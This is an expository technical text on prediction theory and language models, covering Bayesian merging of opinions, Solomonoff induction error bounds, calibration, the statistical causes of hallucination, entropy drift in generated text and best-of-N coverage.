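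A finite total excess forces the predictor's probabilities towards the source's for the whole future, not just for the next token. By the chain rule, the total is the excess accumulated over the first t tokens plus the excess expected afterwards, and the second part must shrink to zero as t increases. That part is an average, over pasts, of a KL divergence that covers everything still to come, so Pinsker's inequality applies to the whole future. When 0.01 bits remain, the source and the predictor differ by less than 6 percentage points, on average over pasts, in the probability they give to any future event, even one that involves infinitely many tokens, such as "this word never appears again".

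Statisticians call this *merging of opinions*, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem about it in 1962. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) describe its use in the philosophy of science in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. Two scientists who start with different probabilities will come to agree as the data arrive, provided those probabilities were not too far apart. The precise condition is *absolute continuity*, which means that any event the predictor gives probability zero must also have probability zero under the source. The largest difference between the predictor's forecasts of the future and the source's then shrinks to zero with probability 1.

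A mixture that includes the source meets this condition because it gives every event at least w times the source's probability. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) emphasises that the result needs no further assumption about the candidates.

The convergence has probability 1 under the source's distribution. In the Bayesian reading that *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes, one forecaster's beliefs play the part of the source, and that forecaster must expect the other to come to agree. The theorem doesn't show whether the actual data will behave like either set of beliefs, and it applies only under absolute continuity.

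Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also gives a proof that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. For example, a mixture over all possible coin biases with a smooth prior gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.7, while a coin with that bias gives it probability 1. These probabilities stay at 0 and 1 after any number of tosses, even though the two forecasts of the next toss converge. No choice of prior solves this problem for every coin, because, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Ryabko showed in 2010 that no single predictor merges in this sense with all of them. This is consistent with the total for a coin, which grows as (1/2) log n and has no finite limit.

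The coin mixture does achieve what Kalai and Lehrer named *weak merging*, which means that its forecasts of the next token, or of any fixed number of upcoming tokens, converge to the source's. The Blackwell–Dubins result also covers forecasts about the entire infinite future.

A total that grows more slowly than n does not guarantee even weak merging. Suppose the source always produces A, and a predictor gives A probability 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives A probability 1/2. Its total excess is 20 bits after a million tokens and grows like log n, not much faster than the coin mixture's. Yet its errors only become rarer, not smaller.

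Such a predictor still agrees with the source on average. Averaged over n steps, the expected total variation distance is at most

√( 0.347 × total excess in bits / n )

which is 0.0026 for 20 bits and a million tokens. It goes to zero whenever the total grows more slowly than n. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) notes that Lehrer and Smorodinsky found a characterisation of this averaged agreement in terms of KL divergence, and that nobody has found a similar one for the convergence of every next prediction.

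A frozen language model lacks even that guarantee, because its total can grow in proportion to n, in which case the bound on its average error never shrinks.

### No date and no rate

A finite total limits how many bad predictions there can be, but not how late they can occur. All of them might come in the first thousand tokens, or the last might come after a trillion.

If the excess falls steadily, a finite total forces it to fall faster than 1/n, where n is the step number. An excess that comes in spikes can still be much larger than 1/n at the spikes. Suppose the excess is 1/k² bits at step 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at every other step. The total is about 1.64 bits. At step 2^20, a little over a million, the excess is 0.0025 bits, which is about 2,600 times larger than 1/n, and the factor keeps growing at later spikes.

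A change in the data can produce such a spike without anyone planning it. Suppose the Bayesian learner over programs is labelling photographs of animals. A 1,000-bit program labels outdoor photographs correctly but fails on indoor ones, while a 1,500-bit program labels both correctly. The learner starts with 2^500 times as much weight on the shorter program. If the first million photographs were all taken outdoors, both programs get every label right, so the ratio of their weights stays the same throughout.

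The learner might lose up to 1,000 bits early on and then almost nothing over the rest of the first million labels. When the indoor photographs arrive, it can lose roughly another 500 bits before the longer program dominates. It can lose all 500 on a single label if the shorter program gives a wrong label probability 1 and no other candidate adds much probability to the correct one. It can also lose them over several hundred mistakes. The total stays within the 1,500-bit limit, and the later loss can't be predicted from the first million labels.

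For Solomonoff induction, the change can come at any time. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) describes a source that prints l zeros and then ones for ever. After the zeros, Solomonoff induction gives the first 1 a probability of at most about 2^−K(l), where K(l) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number l. For most numbers near a million, K(l) is about 20 bits or more. The predictor therefore does very well for a million steps and then incurs a log loss of at least 20 bits on one token, up to a constant. Moving the change to around step one trillion raises that loss to only about 40 bits.

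Chernov and colleagues conclude that nothing useful can be said about how accurate a predictor this general will be at a particular step. But when the data come from a narrow class, such as independent draws from one distribution, the error after n draws is typically about 1/√n.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the convergence of Solomonoff induction on a computable sequence as slower than any computable function. The errors have a finite sum, so this can hold only at scattered steps. At step t, the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of at least about 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the length of the shortest description of t, because some short program follows the sequence until step t and then deviates. Most large numbers have long descriptions, but a few, such as 10^100, have very short ones, and the error at those steps is far larger than at neighbouring steps.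 For any computable rate that shrinks to zero, however slowly, the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many steps.

### Bounding the error still to come

Partway through a text, the same log(1/w) argument bounds a Bayesian mixture's expected excess log loss on the rest, with the source's current weight in place of its prior weight. If the source started with a millionth of the weight and now has half, the expected excess over all the remaining text is at most 1 bit. If it has 99%, the mixture's probability for any future event is within one percentage point of the true probability.

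An untypical stretch of text can also raise the remaining limit. If it reduces the source's weight from a millionth to a billionth, the limit rises from 20 bits to 30. The chance that the weight ever falls by a factor of 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. But using this kind of bound requires knowing which candidate is the source, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the mixture.

For Solomonoff induction, Chernov and colleagues prove that after l tokens x the remaining excess is at most

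K(μ | x) + K(l)

bits, up to a constant. K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source when given x as input. They illustrate the gain with a source that repeats one random picture for ever, where each whole picture counts as a single token. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour contains about 6.3 million bits, and the original bound allows that many errors. After one picture the source is fully known, and the new bound allows only a small constant number. Any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again, so here the new bound is much closer to the truth.

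The term K(l) can be as large as log l or a little more, so this limit may rise as the text gets longer. Chernov and colleagues show that some such term is unavoidable if the bound must cover every possible past, including very untypical ones. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) had already found a version that depends on how untypical the past is for the source instead of on its length, so it does not grow on a typical text. This version requires a modified definition of K, because with the ordinary one the length of x can reveal information, such as the moment when the zeros stop. None of these limits gives a date in practice, since nobody can compute K and the source is unknown.

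### Texts on which the predictions never settle

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as the exceptional texts together have probability zero. Some are unsurprising, such as a fair coin landing heads every time, which makes a mixture that includes biased coins stop predicting 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik asked whether there are also exceptions among texts that look entirely typical of the source. The usual standard for typicality is *Martin-Löf randomness*, which requires a sequence to pass every statistical test of a precisely defined kind that an algorithm can specify. They proved that at least some versions of Solomonoff induction fail to converge on some such sequence.

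The construction uses a fair coin as the source and picks, roughly speaking, the first random sequence in the dictionary order of all infinite binary sequences. It then adds to Solomonoff induction an extra candidate that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences before the chosen one. Wherever the chosen sequence has a 0 followed by a 1, the extra candidate gives the 0 a probability of 1, because a 1 there would lead to a later sequence. If the extra candidate has 8/9 of the prior weight, the predictor gives these 0s a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. This happens at a fraction of the steps that does not shrink to zero.

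On those steps the predictor has a lower log loss than the source, since it gives more probability to the bit that occurs. On other steps its loss is higher by about as much, and its total stays within a fixed number of bits of the source's. Because these gains and losses can cancel, a bounded difference in total loss on one text does not force the predictions to converge. The convergence proof instead adds up expected excesses, which cannot cancel because they are never negative.

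Hutter and Muchnik did not determine whether every version of Solomonoff induction has this defect, but they constructed a less general predictor that converges on all random sequences. Huttegger and colleagues rule the defect out for predictors that a computer can run. They consider computable sources and predictors of binary sequences that give every finite string a positive probability. If the predictor's total excess is finite, the step-by-step excesses have a finite sum on every Martin-Löf random sequence, so the predictions converge on each of these sequences. They also prove that no other sequence has this property for all such predictors.

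## What low excess loss implies for calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%, and so on. Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching the source's probabilities, because a forecast can be too high on some days as long as it is too low on other days with the same forecast. A forecaster with low excess log loss is nearly calibrated, and the proof for yes-or-no predictions is short.

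### Splitting the excess

Let p be the source's probability of "yes" in a particular case, and q the forecast. Collect all the cases with the same forecast q, and let r be the long-run fraction of them in which the answer is yes. Since log(p/q) = log(p/r) + log(r/q), and the same holds for "no", the average excess splits into two parts:

average KL(p‖q) = average KL(r‖q) + average KL(p‖r)

The first part is the loss from miscalibration, which is zero when r always equals q. The second part is the loss from giving the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ.

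Suppose half the days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half a 50% chance, and the forecaster says 80% every day. It rains on 70% of days. The average excess loss is 0.187 bits per day, of which 0.041 come from saying 80% instead of 70%, and 0.147 from not distinguishing the two kinds of day.

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, show that the calibration part equals the log loss the forecaster could have saved by replacing each forecast value with the best fixed substitute, such as 70% wherever the forecast was 80%. Their version compares forecasts with observed frequencies, so it can be defined without a source. They also prove that some randomised forecaster can keep the expected total of this part over T predictions to roughly T^(1/3) on any sequence fixed in advance.

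To get from bits to percentage points, apply Pinsker's inequality to each group of cases with the same forecast. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the second part of the excess is never negative, so

average |r − q| ≤ √( (ln 2)/2 × average excess in bits )

An average excess of 0.01 bits therefore allows an average calibration error of up to about 6 percentage points. Because this limit scales with the square root of the excess, reducing it to 0.6 points requires an excess one hundredth as large. The bound can also be loose. In the rain example it allows an error of 25 points, but the actual error is 10. Since the bound limits only the average, the error in a rare group of cases can be much larger.

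The inequality also gives a lower bound on a language model's excess loss from its calibration error. We can't measure the excess directly, but with enough data we can estimate calibration error by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how often those in each group came true. An average calibration error of 10 percentage points means the excess is at least 0.029 bits per prediction.

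But good calibration does not limit the excess. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a forecaster who always states the yearly average chance of rain. (This is Adam Kalai, not the Ehud Kalai of the merging theorem.) If it rains on 30% of days and the source determines each day's weather with certainty, a constant forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated. Its excess is still 0.881 bits a day, entirely because it does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

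### Calibration without a small excess

The bound above is of little use for a language model's answers to questions. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per token can accumulate 1 bit of excess over a 100-token answer, and the bound then allows a calibration error of 59 percentage points. Yet many language models are well calibrated, so their calibration needs another explanation.

In 2023 Jarosław Błasiok, Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues proposed a condition for calibration called *local loss optimality*, which requires that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would lower its expected loss. The loss itself need not be small. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Changing 70% to 60% in all those cases would lower the expected loss by 0.033 bits per prediction. If training has already made every simple adjustment that lowers the loss, the model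 must be calibrated. The forecaster who always states the average chance of rain meets this condition, because changing that forecast to any other fixed number would not lower the expected loss.

This argument relies on a claim about training instead of a claim about the model's distance from the source. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider the claim plausible because it is weak. A model can be far from the best possible predictor and still have no easy improvements left. Błasiok and colleagues (2024) provided partial theoretical support by proving that if small networks can compute a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments. But the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, which nobody has proved for large language models.

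The argument also explains why some image classifiers are severely overconfident even though their developers train them with log loss. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, people who train classifiers usually care about the error rate and often keep training while the loss on new images rises, whereas people who train language models stop before the loss on new text rises.

### Calibration over meanings

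Calibrated next-token probabilities guarantee little about the meaning of a text. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly generate gibberish. A model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token's probability measures the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

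Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define calibration with a function B that assigns every answer text to a class. For factual questions, all texts that name Paris form one class. The model's probability for a class is the sum of its probabilities for the texts in it. The model's *semantic confidence* is the probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often that class is correct, so that, for example, the class is correct for 70% of the questions on which the model's confidence is 70%.

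Their main theorem is that this kind of calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality for a particular family of adjustments. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every text in the most likely class by a factor that depends only on the confidence, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, a factor of 0.64 turns a confidence of 70% into 60%. They prove the theorem by differentiating the expected loss with respect to the strength of the adjustment. The derivative for cases at a given confidence is proportional to the difference between that confidence and the fraction of correct answers. If the derivative is zero at every confidence, the model is calibrated, and since the loss is a convex function of the strength, no larger adjustment can reduce the loss either.

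The theorem holds for every model, every function B and every distribution of questions. An approximate version also holds, and for log loss it has the same constant as the bound from Pinsker's inequality. If no adjustment of this kind, allowing a somewhat wider range of factors, would reduce log loss by more than 0.01 bits per answer, the average calibration error is at most about 6 percentage points. This would be true even if the excess loss on the whole answer were 50 bits.

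What remains is whether the adjustments are easy for a language model to make. A model produces text one token at a time, so to make a Paris answer less likely it must start changing probabilities at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the change that this requires. The new probability of each token is proportional to the old one times

1 + (f − 1) × g

where f is the factor for the whole class and g is the probability that the answer, if it continues from that token, will end up in the likeliest class. The adjustment is therefore simple if the network can easily compute g, including at the very beginning of the answer. It doesn't need to identify the correct answer, only to predict its own.

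This leads to three predictions. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, should be calibrated when they answer directly. Further training with objectives other than log loss can destroy the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can also destroy it, because a model that must work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer at the start.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Google, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt, sampled 50 answers from the model, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

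| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, a short phrase or one sentence | Nearly all well calibrated, including models with under 1 billion parameters |
| Instruction-tuned | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning on mathematics | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, step-by-step reasoning on mathematics | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

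Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, as one would expect if calibration doesn't depend on being close to the source. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident because the most common of their 50 answers on school mathematics was almost always right, but often made up only a modest share of the 50.

A comparison of three models derived from Mistral-7B helps to isolate the cause. The base model and one trained further on example conversations with ordinary log loss were both better calibrated than the third, whose last stage of training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. So further training does not in itself destroy calibration, and the training objective seems to matter.

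In the most direct test of the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues used five Qwen base models, each with three styles of answer. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did well, the model was usually well calibrated. The failures were the step-by-step reasoning cases and the smallest model answering in full sentences.

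These results are good for a theory with so few assumptions, but the measurements are fairly coarse. With 50 samples, a confidence of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on each question, and the measure of calibration smooths over differences of about 5 percentage points. The theory also covers only the most likely answer. A model would have to learn far too many adjustments to calibrate the probabilities of all possible answers. Finally, the theory requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

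In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) took three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fitted a single number, the temperature, which makes all of a model's next-token distributions flatter or sharper. This improved calibration over the meanings of answers under each of seven definitions of confidence, and it worked better than methods with many more parameters. A simple adjustment could therefore still improve these models' calibration, as the theory predicts for models whose final training did not minimise log loss.

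### Why calibrated models make false statements

For some kinds of fact, calibration makes false statements unavoidable. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and Vempala study hallucination in a deliberately favourable setting, where all the training documents are true, each contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, so the training data does not help to determine whether a statement missing from it is true.

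The definition of calibration used here applies to whole statements. The model is calibrated if, for each probability z, the statements to which it gives probability z have an average probability of z under the source.

The bound depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates this from the data alone. The chance that the next fact will be new is close to the fraction of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call this fraction the monofact rate. They prove that, with probability at least 99%,

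hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 19% of its output.

About 20% of the source's future statements will be new, so roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output must also be statements absent from its training data. Almost all such statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

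The bound is nearly the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that usually repeats a random fact from the training data and otherwise picks a random statement that the data do not contain. If it picks unseen statements at the monofact rate, it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that rate.

The theorem does not apply to every kind of falsehood. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the distinction between arbitrary facts, such as a novel's year of publication, and systematic facts, such as sums, which follow from rules. A model can learn to do new sums correctly. There is also no statistical reason for a model to invent book titles, since most real titles appear many times in a large body of text. The invented references that language models produce must therefore have another cause, such as limited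 capacity.

This is consistent with the earlier results, in which a small excess forces a model's predictions to be close to the source's, because the excess can't be small for arbitrary facts like these. The source here never makes a false statement, so a model that hallucinates at rate h has only 1 − h of its probability left for true statements, and its excess is at least log(1/(1 − h)) bits per document. An excess of 0.01 bits per document would therefore limit hallucination to 0.7%. But no model can reach such a small excess when a fifth of the facts are missing from its training data. In the example, a calibrated model that spreads 20% of its probability evenly over the unseen statements has an excess of at least 4 bits per document, because each new fact gets only a tiny probability.

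### A model with low loss that rarely hallucinates

Once the excess loss reaches a few bits per document, we can infer almost nothing from it about hallucination. Kalai and Vempala show this by taking any language model and building a new one that uses it for 1% of its outputs and recites training text for the other 99%. The recited text is true, so the new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. In the version they work out in detail, the new model instead produces the single word "yay" 99% of the time, which works equally well.

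The new model is a mixture that gives the old one a weight of 1/100, so by the log(1/w) argument its log loss is at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher per document. In a 1,000-token document, that is less than 0.007 bits per token, which would be easy to overlook in a training run, even though someone reading the outputs would notice the change immediately.

The new model is badly calibrated, so the theorem does not require it to hallucinate much. If the old model gave unseen statements the correct probability of 20%, the new one gives them 0.2%. The miscalibration term is then about 0.2, which reduces the lower bound on hallucination to almost zero.

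It also fails the test of local loss optimality. Multiplying the probability of unseen statements by about 100, and reducing the other probabilities to compensate, would lower its loss by about 1.07 bits per document. A network that can represent this adjustment would probably make it during training and start hallucinating again. The absence of easy improvements therefore pushes a trained model towards hallucination more than the size of its loss does.

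### Prompts and "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's model does not include questions or the option of declining to answer them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds both and derives the errors from the more general problem of classifying texts as valid or invalid.

Any language model can serve as such a classifier. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible erroneous texts. Test this rule on an equal mix of valid texts from the source and erroneous texts picked at random. Then

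error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts and δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's and the source's total probability for the texts above the threshold.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a fraction f of the erroneous texts, each of those texts has a probability above the threshold of 1/E, so together they make up at least a fraction f of the model's output. If it rejects a fraction a of the source's texts, a model with a small δ must put about the same fraction of its own output below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of that output, and the rest is errors. The classifier's error rate is the average of f and a, which explains the factor of 2.

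Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after ordinary training. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor has magnitude δ, so if δ is not zero, a small change in the factor would reduce the loss. This argument applies local loss optimality again, but to a single adjustment.

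For arbitrary facts with prompts, such as people's birthdays, the bound on the error rate becomes

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with probability at least 99%. Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, 100 million examples give a lower bound of about 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger.

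The classification argument also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time.

Kalai and colleagues stress that these results do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates, though it is not calibrated to the distribution of text. Later stages of training could make a language model behave more like this program, but they argue that the usual tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.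 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

### Which departures from calibration help

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a less calibrated model need not hallucinate less, though Kalai and Vempala's title might suggest otherwise. Working in Kalai and Vempala's setting, they study the innovation rate, which is the share of a model's output that is absent from its training data. Calibration matters only because it forces this rate up when facts are missing. A badly calibrated model with an innovation rate of 5% still hallucinates about 5% of the time. With a million possible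 falsehoods for every fact, their bound implies that, with probability 99%, at least 99.99% of the new statements are false, however large the training set is.

The 99%-recitation model avoids hallucination because it outputs almost nothing new. This framework allows no better way, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that proves a new theorem or does a new sum violates that assumption. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination without reducing novelty.

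In a small experiment, they trained simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and four language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews correlated closely with the innovation rate. This is some evidence that the relationship holds even when its assumptions fail, but judging whether a text could be a review is very different from judging whether a statement is true.

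Other evidence also suggests that the direction of the miscalibration matters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Miao and Kearns, who gave selected training examples extra weight. This miscalibrated the model by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned with high confidence, and cut hallucinations by up to 40%. The same paper finds that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example, makes models less calibrated and more prone to hallucinate. This miscalibration seems to move probability away from known facts.

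Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that confident hallucination is a form of miscalibration. This only appears to contradict Kalai and Vempala, because the two groups define miscalibration differently. Hu and colleagues compare a model's confidence in an answer with how often such answers are correct, while Kalai and Vempala compare the probabilities it assigns to statements with how often the source produces them.

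A model that has never seen someone's birthday can satisfy both definitions by giving each date a probability of 1/365. Its confidence of about 0.3% in any one date is then correct, but almost every date it states is wrong. The person asking sees only the date, not its probability. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

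## From next-token loss to generated text

Developers measure a model's log loss on text that the source wrote. When the model generates text, it continues its own output, and one odd token can take it into a context unlike anything in the training data. It isn't obvious that a loss measured on the source's contexts limits how the model behaves in such a context.

A bound on next-token loss also constrains generated text, because the next-token excess losses add up to the KL divergence between the source and the model over whole texts, and the model generates text from exactly this whole-text distribution. Pinsker's inequality therefore uses the total excess loss over the text to bound how much the source and the model can differ in the probability of any event in the finished text.

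For a model with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per token, the inequality limits the difference in probability to about 6 percentage points for a single token. The limit grows with the length of the text and exceeds 100 points by 289 tokens, at which point it no longer rules anything out. A text of 1,000 tokens, with a total excess of 10 bits, is well past that length. To keep the 6-point limit for the whole text, the total excess would have to be 0.01 bits, or 0.00001 bits per token.

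A cleverer inequality would not help much. Suppose that at each step the model has a 0.69% chance of producing a token that the source never would, and otherwise matches the source. Its excess is 0.01 bits per token. It avoids such errors for 1,000 tokens with probability 2^−10, so 99.9% of its texts contain at least one. What it does after the first error has no effect on its loss, because the source never produces that context. If the total excess were 0.01 bits, only 0.7% of the texts would contain an error. (The feedback can be stronger for an agent, whose outputs also affect what it observes.)

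### Entropy drift

One easily measured symptom of this problem is that generated text tends to become more random as it gets longer. Braverman and colleagues studied this effect by comparing two averages of the negative logarithm of the model's probability for a text. The average over the source's texts is the model's log loss, and the average over the model's own texts is its entropy. The two would be equal if the model matched the source.

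Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the averages, provided that the quantity has a maximum. To give it one, Braverman and colleagues mix a small share of uniformly random text into the model's distribution, so that no text has a probability too close to zero. For long texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and an average excess of ε nats per token, the gap per token is then at most about

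√(2εT) × log M

The entropy of a distribution over M tokens is at most log M, so this bound is useless once the total excess reaches half a nat (about 0.7 bits).

Their worst case is a model that follows the source but, at each of T steps, has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random tokens. Its total excess log loss is about 1.44 bits, however large T is. For 1,000 tokens that is less than 0.0015 bits per token, yet the model has switched by the end in 63% of the generated texts, and about 37% of generated tokens are random.

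Real models drift too. Braverman and colleagues gave four language models real text to continue and measured the entropy after 700 generated words. They report it as *perplexity*, 2 to the power of the entropy or loss in bits, which can be read as the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own text, a difference of about 1.4 bits per token. The other three models drifted by 0.3 to 0.7 bits.

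Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether larger models drift less, using four families of models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text and generating up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising.

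Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and loss as model size increased. They also predicted its exponent from a deliberately simple theory. In this theory, a model trains on m tokens drawn independently from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model generates normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in training, and then it derails into more random text. The chance of derailing at each step is the share of the training data made up of such tokens, which also determines how often a calibrated model must hallucinate. This share shrinks like m^(1/α − 1), which is very slow when α is close to 1, as it usually is for words.

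| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only 26% if the exponent is −0.13, and by 55% if it is −0.35. The theory gets the difference between prose and code roughly right, but the comparison covers only three kinds of text. It also assumes that developers increase training data and model size together, because the prediction is about the amount of data and the measurements are about model size. Most of these developers have not published their training data, so Cao and colleagues can only speculate that the newer families do better because of cleaner and less varied text late in training.

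### Reducing the drift

People who use language models rarely see them derail, because developers make the models' output less random. They can lower the temperature, or truncate each next-token distribution by removing the least likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text, which means that the model gave less probability to some of what people write. Instruction tuning generally had the same effect, and some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. (Llama 3 was an exception, possibly because of a fault in how the experiment handled its tokens.)

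In principle, the loss does not have to rise. Braverman and colleagues take the model's probability for each whole text, raise it to a fixed power, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If they choose the power that minimises the log loss, the new model's entropy equals its loss, and that loss is no higher than the original model's. The argument is the same as the one from local loss optimality, with entropy in place of the accuracy of answers. The rescaling is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible text. A practical approximation with one token of lookahead reduced the perplexity of one older network's generated text by almost 20 points.

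Cao and colleagues look ahead to the end of the text instead. For each candidate token, their method estimates the *future entropy*, meaning how random the rest of the text would be if the model chose that token. The adjusted log-probability is, up to rescaling,

(1 + a) × original log-probability − a × future entropy

where a is a number fitted separately at each position to minimise the loss. When a is positive, a rare word that leads back to ordinary prose loses less probability than an equally rare word that leads to gibberish. The fitting starts at the last token and works backwards, because the future entropy at each position depends on the adjustments made later in the text.

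The method assumes that some learning algorithm can predict the future entropy for any candidate next token, with a small average error δ on new text from the source. If so, the remaining gap between entropy and loss is at most about 2δ per token, plus a term for imperfect fitting, and the loss is no higher than the original model's. Cao and colleagues describe the procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors, each with its own set of sampled continuations. The theorem therefore shows that drift can be corrected without raising the loss if the assumption holds, but it doesn't provide a practical way to do so. The procedure also corrects only the gap between entropy and loss, so the corrected model can still write false or harmful text.

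### Coverage and repeated sampling

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from a model, scores them, and keeps the best one. If the scores identify good responses, only one of the N needs to be good. The model must still put enough probability on good responses, a property called *coverage*. If good responses have a total probability of 1%, 100 samples miss them all 37% of the time, and 500 samples miss them all 0.7% of the time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a mix of prompts. If C is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of a best possible response, best-of-N fails to find one at most C/N of the time.

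A total excess of 10 bits looks much less serious when measured by coverage. In the earlier example, 99.9% of the model's texts contained an error, but the model gave every error-free text 1/1,024 of the probability that the source gives it. A set of 5,000 samples would include at least one error-free text more than 99% of the time, and a checker that recognises errors could find it.

Chen and colleagues define the *coverage profile*, Cov_N, as the share of the source's responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of the source's probability, so a lower value means better coverage. If Cov_100 is 5%, choosing the best of about 920 model samples is enough to come within 6 percentage points of the source's own success rate on any task with a reliable scorer. With only 50 samples, there is some task on which the model falls at least 2.5 points short. The guarantee is less useful when the source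 rarely produces good responses. If only a tenth of the source's responses are correct, the 5% to which the model gives too little probability could include half of the correct ones.

A bound on the total excess gives a bound on coverage, but a weak one:

Cov_N ≤ total excess in bits / (log N − 1.44)

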